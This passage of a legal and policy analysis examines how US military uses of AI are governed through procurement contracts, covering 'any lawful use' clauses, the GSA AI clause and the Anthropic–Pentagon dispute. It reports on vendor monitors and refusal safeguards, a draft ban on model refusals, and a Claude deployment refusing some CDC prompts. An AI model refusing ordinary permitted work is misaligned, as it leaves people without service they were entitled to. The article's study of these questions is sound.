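# Procurement contracts as the rulebook for military uses of AI

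## How the US military buys AI, and what a usage clause is

The United States armed forces buy advanced language models from commercial companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which also sell to businesses and the public. Each sale is made under a written agreement, and some of these agreements contain a usage clause, a term on what the buyer may or may not do with the product. The clause might bar the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) from using a model for mass surveillance of Americans, or it might allow every lawful use.

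In February 2026 usage clauses became the subject of a public dispute, when the Pentagon set out to exclude Anthropic because the company would not give up two limits on the military's use of its Claude models. Much of the commentary was about which side should win. A more basic question is what kind of rule a company and the Pentagon make when they agree on a model's permitted uses, and whether that rule can do what people expect of a law.

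### One sentence, as a statute and as a contract term

If a rule against the armed forces using AI for mass surveillance of Americans is to become a statute, it starts as a public bill. Members of Congress debate the wording, witnesses testify for and against it, and the votes are recorded. Once in force, the statute binds every service and covers every model, whoever built it. It still applies under the next defence secretary, courts can rule on its meaning, and repealing it takes another act of Congress.

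If the same sentence is in a contract between the Pentagon and one company, it binds only those two parties and covers only that company's product. The parties often keep the text private, and they can change it whenever they both agree. In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, as the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman recounts in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* A restriction in one agreement doesn't apply to the other three, so officials who dislike it can take the work to a competitor.

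The government is also an unusual party to bargain with because federal agencies can typically order changes to the work mid-contract and can end a contract for convenience, meaning without any fault by the vendor. The Pentagon can therefore escape an unwelcome clause by ending the contract. The vendor has leverage because the Pentagon would then lose the product too.

Procurement regulations sit between statutes and individual contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and its defence supplement (DFARS) are published rules that supply standard clauses for most federal contracts. Agencies normally change these rules by publishing a draft and taking comments. Some purchases bypass the FAR and DFARS.

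### What the purchasing route does to a vendor's terms

AI companies publish usage policies that list the uses they permit and forbid. A policy binds a customer only if it becomes part of the contract, which depends a good deal on how the customer buys.

The most common federal route, according to Tillipman, is commercial purchase under Part 12 of the FAR, which treats an AI system as ordinary software. Part 12 limits the requirements an agency may add beyond what is customary in the market, so the government starts from the same standard terms as other customers, including the vendor's usage policy. An agency that wants wider rights has to ask for them, often has to pay for them, and may be refused.

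In two cases, agencies have even less room to change the vendor's terms. When an agency turns on an AI feature, such as Microsoft Copilot, in software it already licenses, the existing agreement governs the feature, and changing the AI terms means reopening the whole deal. When an agency orders from the catalogue of the General Services Administration, the government's central buying office, it takes the terms that office negotiated and generally cannot override them.

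On these routes, a vendor's prohibition is an ordinary commercial default, and Tillipman writes that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time. The Pentagon tried to replace that default in its January 2026 AI strategy memo, which demanded "any lawful use" language in AI contracts.

The default also has a drawback for the government, because it protects a vendor's secrets as well as its usage policy. According to an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation about agencies' use of AI in writing rules, an agency that buys as an ordinary customer is poorly placed to compel disclosure of a model's training data, weights or audit logs. An agency could instead negotiate tailored terms under Part 15 of the FAR, which gives it the most room to write clauses on use, data and transparency, but the process is slow and agencies in a hurry avoid it.

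The Pentagon used other transaction agreements for its 2025 deals with the four AI companies. These are flexible agreements for research, prototypes and some production, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) does not govern them. Anthropic's was a two-year prototype agreement. The parties can write in a company's prohibitions or the Pentagon's right to unlimited use, but no standard clause covers what they leave out. The Contract Disputes Act, which gives ordinary contractors a process for bringing claims against the government, does not apply, so a company has only the dispute procedure it negotiated. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) concludes that outsiders cannot tell whether a company's "red lines" are enforceable without knowing which type of agreement contains them.

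The developer may also have no direct sale to the military at all. An integrator is a contractor that builds another company's model into the system it sells. Claude reached classified networks this way, inside the Maven Smart System, intelligence and targeting software from the company Palantir. In early 2026 the chain ran like this:

> Anthropic (makes Claude) → Palantir (builds Claude into Maven) → a military command (buys Maven) → an officer (acts on what Maven displays)

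The first arrow is a commercial agreement between two companies. The second is a government contract that Anthropic did not sign. The third consists of orders and training, not a contract. A limit on the use of Claude reaches the officer only if Palantir accepts it and writes it into its own contract with the military, and a commander then turns it into an instruction that the officer knows about. In procurement law, flow-down is a main contractor's duty to put a clause into its contracts with subcontractors. It passes terms from the customer towards the suppliers, whereas a developer's usage limit has to pass from supplier to customer, which depends on the integrator's willingness to include it.

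Anthropic had its own agreement with the Pentagon at the same time. Tillipman argues that a direct agreement may not settle how the military uses the model in the field, because the integrator's agreement may have different terms. The integrator's terms mattered a great deal because, according to a *Washington Post* report she cites, Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign while running in Maven. The number of contracts on the integrator's side is also growing. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record, a standing programme in its budget, in March 2026, while the Army held its own Maven contract and the Marine Corps its own licence.

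### The law that applies with or without a clause

Some legal limits apply on every route, whether or not a vendor agrees to them. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) regulates electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes and gives a special court a role in approving it. The law of armed conflict, which rests on treaties and custom, requires forces to distinguish fighters from civilians and prohibits attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military gain. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, restates part of this for AI. It requires national security uses of AI to stay consistent with the Constitution and privacy law, and holds commanders responsible for ensuring that they do. Like most presidential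 memoranda, it ends with a proviso that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court.

Copying one of these rules into a contract does not change the military's duties, but it can still matter because it gives the company its own grounds to complain if the rule is broken. Tillipman explains that an AI company generally cannot sue over someone else's Fourth Amendment rights but can treat the same conduct as a breach of its contract, though the remedy for a breach is usually money and usually comes late.

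The main rule on autonomous weapons, by contrast, is the Pentagon's own policy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from a human operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires that they be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must review and approve a system before formal development. Before fielding, it needs approval again, this time from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman. They check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that testing has been realistic.

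The directive has wide exceptions. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons, where an operator picks the targets, do not need senior review, and neither do certain supervised defences of bases, ships and vehicles against incoming fire. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

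In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive's text is looser, because "appropriate" judgment can mean a commander's decision to launch a system that then finds its own targets.

The directive also barely restricts the way the military was using Claude. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that cues and ranks possible targets, as long as an operator makes the decision, so a model that proposes targets to an officer would need no senior review even if the Pentagon counted it as part of a weapon. Bondar and Mande object that officials still apply the category to the drone or the missile, even though target selection is moving into the software that commands them. They want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets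 without an operator. The gap is partly hypothetical for now. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* finds no public evidence that the Pentagon uses any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

Because the directive is policy, the executive branch can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. In the June memorandum, the president ordered an update within 90 days, by early September 2026, and a review every year after that. No new version was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in June to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire and whether 90 days allowed enough analysis.

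### "Regulation by contract" and the case for it

Tillipman calls the resulting arrangement "regulation by contract" and judges it "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". She accepts vendor restrictions on the government as ordinary procurement law, but objects to leaving questions about domestic surveillance and lethal targeting to a system that Congress and the agencies built for buying things.

She gives several reasons. The deals are bilateral, so they lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes. The government interprets the terms first and acts on its interpretation, and a company that disagrees can usually only file a dispute afterwards. In practice, enforcement then depends on the vendor's safety stack, the technical controls such as classifiers and monitoring around its model, and the vendor may lose control of these once the model runs inside someone else's platform. The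 administration is also removing requirements from the FAR that no statute compels, so more depends on what the two parties negotiate. She wants answers from Congress and the courts. Another Lawfare article, on the government's growing use of systems like Claude, similarly predicts that procurement will gradually displace more democratically accountable ways of making policy.

There is a respectable case for setting rules through procurement, though its best evidence comes from civilian government. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* reports on cities where staff must vet all software purchases, including AI, for quality and risk, and on some that now require reviewers with training in AI. Vetting at the point of purchase catches a system before anyone uses it, and a city can introduce it without waiting for a legislature. Speed matters for the military too. The Pentagon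 took more than ten years to replace the first version of Directive 3000.09, while OpenAI and the Pentagon announced changes to their agreement within days of signing it. The White House also clearly accepts making policy through contracts. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

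The city example applies only in part. The city uses its purchasing power to hold suppliers, and itself, to a standard, whereas in the military disputes the supplier proposes the limit and the public body resists it. This reversal gives the Pentagon a strong argument against letting a vendor veto lawful operations, because voters choose the president and the Senate confirms the defence secretary, but neither has a say in who runs a software company. The argument does much less to justify leaving the military as the sole judge of what is lawful. According to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the June memorandum places accountability in the chain of command and not with outside regulators.

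Using procurement to govern AI takes skilled people to write good clauses and more of them to check those clauses. In *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), Tillipman argues that retirements, buyouts and staff cuts are shrinking the Pentagon's acquisition workforce just as its AI strategy gives that workforce more discretion to waive requirements.

### Five questions for every clause

Whether a usage clause can stand in for legislation depends on three things that legislation normally provides. Transparency means outsiders can learn what the rule is and how officials apply it. Accountability means anyone who breaks or loosens the rule must answer to someone who can impose consequences. Due process means notice and a fair hearing before the government acts against a person or company. Five questions apply these standards to a contract term.

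1. Who can read the term? This is the test of transparency. Nobody can object to a secret rule, or notice a breach of it.
2. Who decides what the term means? Words like "surveillance" and "lawful" leave room for argument, and a military that interprets its own limits escapes much of the accountability that those limits promise.
3. Who can enforce the term, and does enforcement come before the use or after it? This also tests accountability. A classifier can stop a request as it arrives. A claim for damages comes months or years later, and money does not undo a strike or a search.
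4. Who gets a hearing before a decision falls on them? Here the test is due process, for two very different groups: the vendor that faces exclusion, and the people whom the military watches or targets with the model. A contract can give the vendor a hearing. The second group are not parties to it.
5. Who can change the term? Accountability is at stake once more, because voters can punish a legislator who weakens a law but seldom hear of an amended contract. For the same reason the question tests transparency too.

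Directive 3000.09 provides a baseline because it applies to autonomous weapons even when a contract has no clause on them. The text is public, but after the 2023 revision officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department interprets the directive itself. The directive's strength is that it is enforced before a weapon is used, but every official who can approve a weapon or waive the review works for the department that wants the weapon. Outsiders get no hearing under the directive, and the Pentagon can change the text on its own or on the president's order.

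## The "any lawful use" clause

An "any lawful use" clause gives the government the right to use an AI model for every purpose the law allows, with no further limits from the vendor. It reverses the commercial default, so the vendor has to bargain for each limit it wants to keep. In 2026, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA) both tried to make such language standard, the Pentagon by ordering it in a memo and the GSA by publishing a draft for comment.

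### The January memo

In the Department of War's AI strategy memo (2026), issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also told the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services within 180 days, a period that ended on 8 July. The demand for unconstrained models also affects which companies can win contracts at all.

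Both appear in a paragraph on what "responsible AI" means at the Pentagon, under a heading that contrasts "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Three days later, in a speech on the same theme, Hegseth said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars" (quoted by the law blog Inside Government Contracts in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026).

Most of the memo is about speed, and some of its other orders weaken the internal checks that remain once a vendor's limits are gone. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and told staff that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In *Governance as a "Blocker"*, Tillipman objects that the board treats oversight as an exception to be negotiated instead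 of the baseline.

It is unclear whether the under secretary met the July deadline. In February Inside Government Contracts noted that the Pentagon had not released the wording, and no standard defence clause was publicly known by early December. The Pentagon may have circulated one internally. It may also be writing "any lawful use" into agreements one at a time, as it did with OpenAI. A standard clause would not have set the terms of the most important deals, because the 2025 agreements with the four AI companies were other transaction agreements, which contain only what the parties negotiate.

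The Pentagon does distribute template AI contract language on other subjects. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's pricing and contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders templates for solicitations and final contracts. The templates implement President Trump's 2025 order requiring models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Harper's account does not mention any terms on permitted uses. According to one attachment, the further a contractor is from the model's developer, the less it can usually tell the government about the model. Usage clauses face the same difficulty.

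Trump's June memorandum gave the policy presidential backing a month before the deadline, although it does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". It bars any vendor "capability to prevent use of" a system the armed forces depend on, as well as material changes made without the government's approval. The White House's order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies also applies to subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each exception to two presidential advisers.

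Nguyen and Horowitz, and lawyers at Crowell & Moring (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026), read the termination order as aimed at companies that limit how the government uses their products, though its text is less clear. A written prohibition gives a company no capability to stop anything, but a classifier that blocks requests arguably does, so a vendor's technical safeguards may be more exposed than its usage policy. One interviewee told Breaking Defense (2026) that the memorandum guides the officials who negotiate, "but it depends on the contract you write".

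### The GSA clause, from draft to deviation

Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* points out that the GSA published its draft on 6 March, soon after federal agencies received the order to stop using Anthropic's products. The clause, numbered GSAR 552.239-7001 in the GSA's supplement to the FAR, was meant for the catalogue from which agencies order commercial products.

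GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was more detailed than anything the Pentagon had made public. The contractor would have granted an "irrevocable" licence, for the duration of the contract, to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

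The draft's ban on refusals was narrower than it looks because it did not oblige anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Refusals learned in training could therefore have stayed, but vendors would have had to remove those produced by filters or standing instructions, which run outside the model and can be switched off. Two vendors with identical usage policies would have had different obligations if one enforced its policy through training and the other through filters or instructions.

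The draft also made the main contractor answerable for any "service provider" that supplied the model without signing the contract. A reseller would therefore have had to promise that another company's model would not refuse requests because of that company's policies. An "eyes off" rule restricted human review of government data, including prompts and outputs, to what was necessary to run the system or respond to incidents, so a vendor would have had little chance of noticing a use it objected to. The parties could agree to revise the licence for a single order, so a vendor with enough leverage could still have restored its limits one agency at a time.

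After industry pushed back, the GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and left the clause out of the next catalogue update, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On 17 June the GSA published a revision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) announced listening sessions and set a 3 August deadline for comments.

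The revision dropped the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of the contract. The revision would also have required the government to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The government could still have terminated for convenience, which requires no fault.

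The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the "narrower license grant" in its August comments, and most of the remaining complaints were about other issues. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia disliked the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the rules on "unbiased AI". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that the clause still departed from commercial practice. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of a listening session on 14 July, participants pointed out that the clause would override commercial licence terms.

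The GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October, as a class deviation, which is an order to use terms that differ from the published acquisition rules. It added the clause by updating a memo, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), first issued in January to carry out an order to cut back procurement regulations.

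The narrower wording of the two disputed terms probably survived. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) goes through the changes after June and reports no return of the broad licence or the refusal ban, though the GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) confirms that the clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. However, the clause now seems to contain less that could conflict with a vendor's usage policy. Much depends on how broadly each contract describes its purpose.

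| | Pentagon memo, 9 January | GSA draft, 6 March | GSA revision, 17 June | GSA final text, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "any lawful use" | "any lawful Government purpose" | The contract's purposes and scope | Probably as in June |
| Vendor's limits | Models "free from usage policy constraints" | No refusals based on "discretionary policies" | No ban on refusals | No reported return of the ban |
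| Government's right to suspend use | Not covered | "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed" | As in March | "at any time" |
| Public comment | None | To 3 April | To 3 August | Promised for a later formal rulemaking |

### What the word "lawful" does

The "any lawful use" clause forbids only what the law already forbids, and in practice it removes the vendor's own limits.

Like any legal rule copied into a contract, the word "lawful" gives the vendor a claim of its own, because an unlawful use would fall outside the licence. To pursue the claim, the vendor would have to learn of the use, which is difficult when the model runs on a classified network, and then show that it was illegal.

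Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government is the first to decide whether its own use is lawful. Suppose an intelligence officer wants a model to search a large file of purchased data about Americans. The officer may ask a military lawyer, who applies the department's reading of the law, and a hard case may go up to the general counsel or the Justice Department. All of these people work for the executive branch. A court could disagree later, but only if someone affected finds out and can prove enough to sue.

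Many of the restraints on military AI are also policy, not law. A weapon that skipped the senior review required by Directive 3000.09 might violate the directive and still count as a lawful use. Hegseth's board can waive such requirements in general, but it is unclear whether its authority extends to the directive, which has its own waiver procedure.

Finally, the meaning of "lawful" can change without anyone amending the contract. If Congress repeals a privacy statute, or the Justice Department adopts a looser reading of one, an "any lawful use" clause that isn't tied to the law as of a particular date becomes more permissive the same day. A vendor that signed because it was content with the law in 2026 has no control over later changes. Conversely, a new statute against a particular use would immediately restrict every contract with this clause.

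### The case for the clause

The government's case starts from elected officials' authority over the military, which the June memorandum traces from elections down to the people who carry out a mission. A vendor's prohibition puts an unelected company into that chain and lets it interpret its own rule. This raises a similar concern to a military that interprets its own limits, because a vendor can read "surveillance" broadly one month and narrowly the next. It can also rewrite its policy when its managers change, and it owes the public no explanation.

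The military also risks losing a model in the middle of an operation. The June memorandum calls for a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict" and criticises dependence on single vendors. Vendors sometimes enforce their terms, as when Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli military unit in September 2025. A commander who has built planning around a model and moved staff away from the older method cannot easily replace the model overnight. Filters can cause a smaller version of the same problem, since an officer may not learn of a limit until the model declines an urgent request.

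Uniform terms also have practical value. Hegseth wants leading models available to three million civilian and military personnel, and wants program managers to buy systems with parts they can swap quickly. If each vendor kept its own list of forbidden uses, an officer would need to know which model was running inside a system that day and which rules came with it. A planning tool could become off limits for some tasks because an integrator had switched model suppliers. One standard also spares small vendors and overworked contracting officers a separate negotiation over every prohibition.

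According to GovCon Wire's summary, the Pentagon also argued in its dispute with Anthropic that it follows the law and would not engage in the autonomous weapons use or domestic surveillance that worried the company, so Anthropic should permit all lawful uses. On this view, the vendor's prohibitions only give a private company a veto over lawful uses.

### The case against it

Critics answer that the law was written for older capabilities. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not need a warrant to search phone location data bought from commercial brokers, even when the data covered Americans. It had approved such searches only five times in two and a half years, and the human work involved helped keep the number low. A language model that can link location records to names, purchases and social media posts removes much of that work, and the legal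 position would be the same however many searches the agency ran. A vendor's ban on mass surveillance would prohibit such searches on a large scale, while an "any lawful use" clause would allow them as long as the agency's reading of the law stood.

The assurance that the Pentagon follows the law does not settle the disagreement, which is over uses that the law may permit. If the Pentagon has no plans for such uses, a prohibition restricts it little today. It can fairly reply that it should not need a supplier's permission if circumstances change. But an informal assurance binds nobody after the officials who gave it have left. Privacy advocates have similar doubts about the June memorandum's promises. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's language on constitutional rights "lip service".

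Vendors also forbid some uses because they judge their models too unreliable for them. A lawful use can still be a bad idea, for example if the model makes errors that a tired operator will miss. Tillipman argues that the clause shifts responsibility for managing such risks to the government. That could be reasonable for a buyer with strong testing and plenty of specialist staff. But the January memo lists testing and contracting among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and the Pentagon's acquisition workforce is shrinking.

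The arguments for the clause also don't justify everything it grants. A contract could protect the military against a cut-off by forbidding the vendor to disable a model during an operation, or by requiring months of notice, and still list prohibited uses, with a security-cleared arbitrator to settle disputes. The GSA's March draft covered both cut-offs and permitted uses in one sentence, which granted an irrevocable licence for any lawful purpose. The need for uniformity favours one rule for all vendors, but that rule could be a common list of prohibitions. The argument from authority is harder to answer, because somebody has to decide which uses are allowed and the elected government has a stronger claim to do so than a vendor. But that argument supports a decision by Congress at least as well as one by the Pentagon's purchasing office.

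### Rules by comment and rules by memo

The two clauses had similar wording in March but went through very different processes. Because the GSA published its text, companies could object to specific provisions, such as the licence and the refusal ban, and both had been removed three months later. The Pentagon has never published a draft of its clause. Vendors can object to it in negotiations and citizens can object to the policy in general, but neither can propose better wording without seeing the existing text.

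Publishing a draft also let an outsider improve the text. The final GSA clause protects records that reveal how the government works or that would let someone infer its nonpublic activities. According to Will, this definition of protected records resembles one Tillipman proposed at the July listening session.

Still, the GSA process is only a partial substitute for legislation. Its best-documented participants were companies that sell to the government, and they had commercial reasons to dislike an irrevocable licence. On that point, their interests overlapped with those of people who fear surveillance, but on others they diverged. For example, contractors also pressed for lighter duties to pass the clause down to subcontractors, which can make a clause harder to enforce. The people an agency might watch with these models have no trade association to represent them at a listening session.

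The final step was a memo in both cases. Robles (2026) notes in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the GSA text includes changes industry had asked for, and one reaction quoted in Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, was "Hallelujah." But nothing obliged the GSA to adopt those changes through a deviation, and it can withdraw the clause the same way. The Pentagon could have published a draft of its clause before issuing it by class deviation, so a need for speed does not explain the secrecy very well. The GSA took less than seven months from first draft to final text, and the Pentagon's order is almost eleven months old.

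The GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another comment period but has set no date for it. Contracting officers could use the clause as soon as the memo came out, without waiting for 19 October, and they can add it to existing contracts at their discretion.

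## Anthropic's two prohibitions and the courts

The public knows a good deal about Anthropic's usage clause because the company sued and government lawyers filed the emails and memos behind the Pentagon's decision. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results, four weeks apart. Neither ruled on whether the armed forces may use AI in the ways Anthropic wanted to forbid.

### What the clause was

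Since March 2025 the military had used a version of the model called Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, who agreed to a special usage policy. By January 2026 this policy was looser than the commercial one, and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as Judge Rita Lin recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026).

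Anthropic could do very little to police the two prohibitions. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect a harmful request and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded risk scores for prompts. Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts, so it would have learned that an officer had ignored the policy only if someone else reported it. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. Lin therefore described the policy as "a purely contractual limit".

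Separately, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a written set of principles that the company calls a constitution. This training mattered much more in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided on 25 September 2026.

For two years officials raised no security objection to any of this. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company its two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Government lawyers later pointed repeatedly to Claude's refusal of some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Staff there were using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

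### The ultimatum of 24 February

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memo turned this into a general demand. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months.

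Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Meanwhile, the disagreement became public through press reports, an essay by Amodei in January and an interview he gave to the *New York Times* on 12 February.

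Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats contradict each other, because the first treats Claude as too dangerous for military systems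 and the second treats it as too important to do without.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", and that the decision was final.

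The formal reasons came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and on 3 March Hegseth made determinations under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### A question to Palantir

Michael wrote in his memo that, during active military operations, Anthropic's leadership had raised questions with another company about a use of Claude that Anthropic's terms with the main contractor "clearly permitted". The memo relied partly on this exchange, which made him worry that Anthropic might cause its software to stop working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record say that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's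 role in the operation of 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic replied that the Pentagon had misunderstood. Amodei told officials before the designation that the company did not object to that use, which the government does not dispute. Lin added that nothing in the record shows what the executive was asking about, which might have been Claude's ability to do the task, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use.

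The appeals court instead described the episode as a dispute over whether the prohibitions barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that the terms clearly permitted it. Either way, a company that cannot see how the military uses its model can find out only by asking, and Anthropic's asking became one of the Pentagon's reasons for distrusting it.

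Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December the company's leaders had said officials could call them in real time to seek an exception to a prohibition. Lin treated this as an offer to loosen the policy and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other say over operations. Still, the Pentagon's objection is easy to understand, since a commander who needed an exception during an operation would have had to telephone a software company. Directive 3000.09 also allows exceptions in urgent cases, but a public official grants them.

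### Two statutes about supply chain risk

Congress passed both statutes to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Under each, the official in charge must find in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Their definitions of the risk differ by a few words, and much of the litigation has been about those words.

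| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
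| Notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, beforehand unless the need is urgent |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |
| Result | Set aside, 27 August | Upheld, 25 September |

Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 Act, and they must start there, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from carrying out the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation while her case continued. On 8 April a D.C. Circuit panel declined to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic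 PBC v. United States Department of War*. They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported, and they expedited the case.

The Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic more simply through ordinary procurement channels, but it chose a rarely used security statute instead, as the Yale Journal on Regulation pointed out after the oral argument in May.

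### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all its claims, meaning she decided them without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She began with the First Amendment. A company alleging retaliation has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can then defend itself by proving it would have done the same thing anyway.

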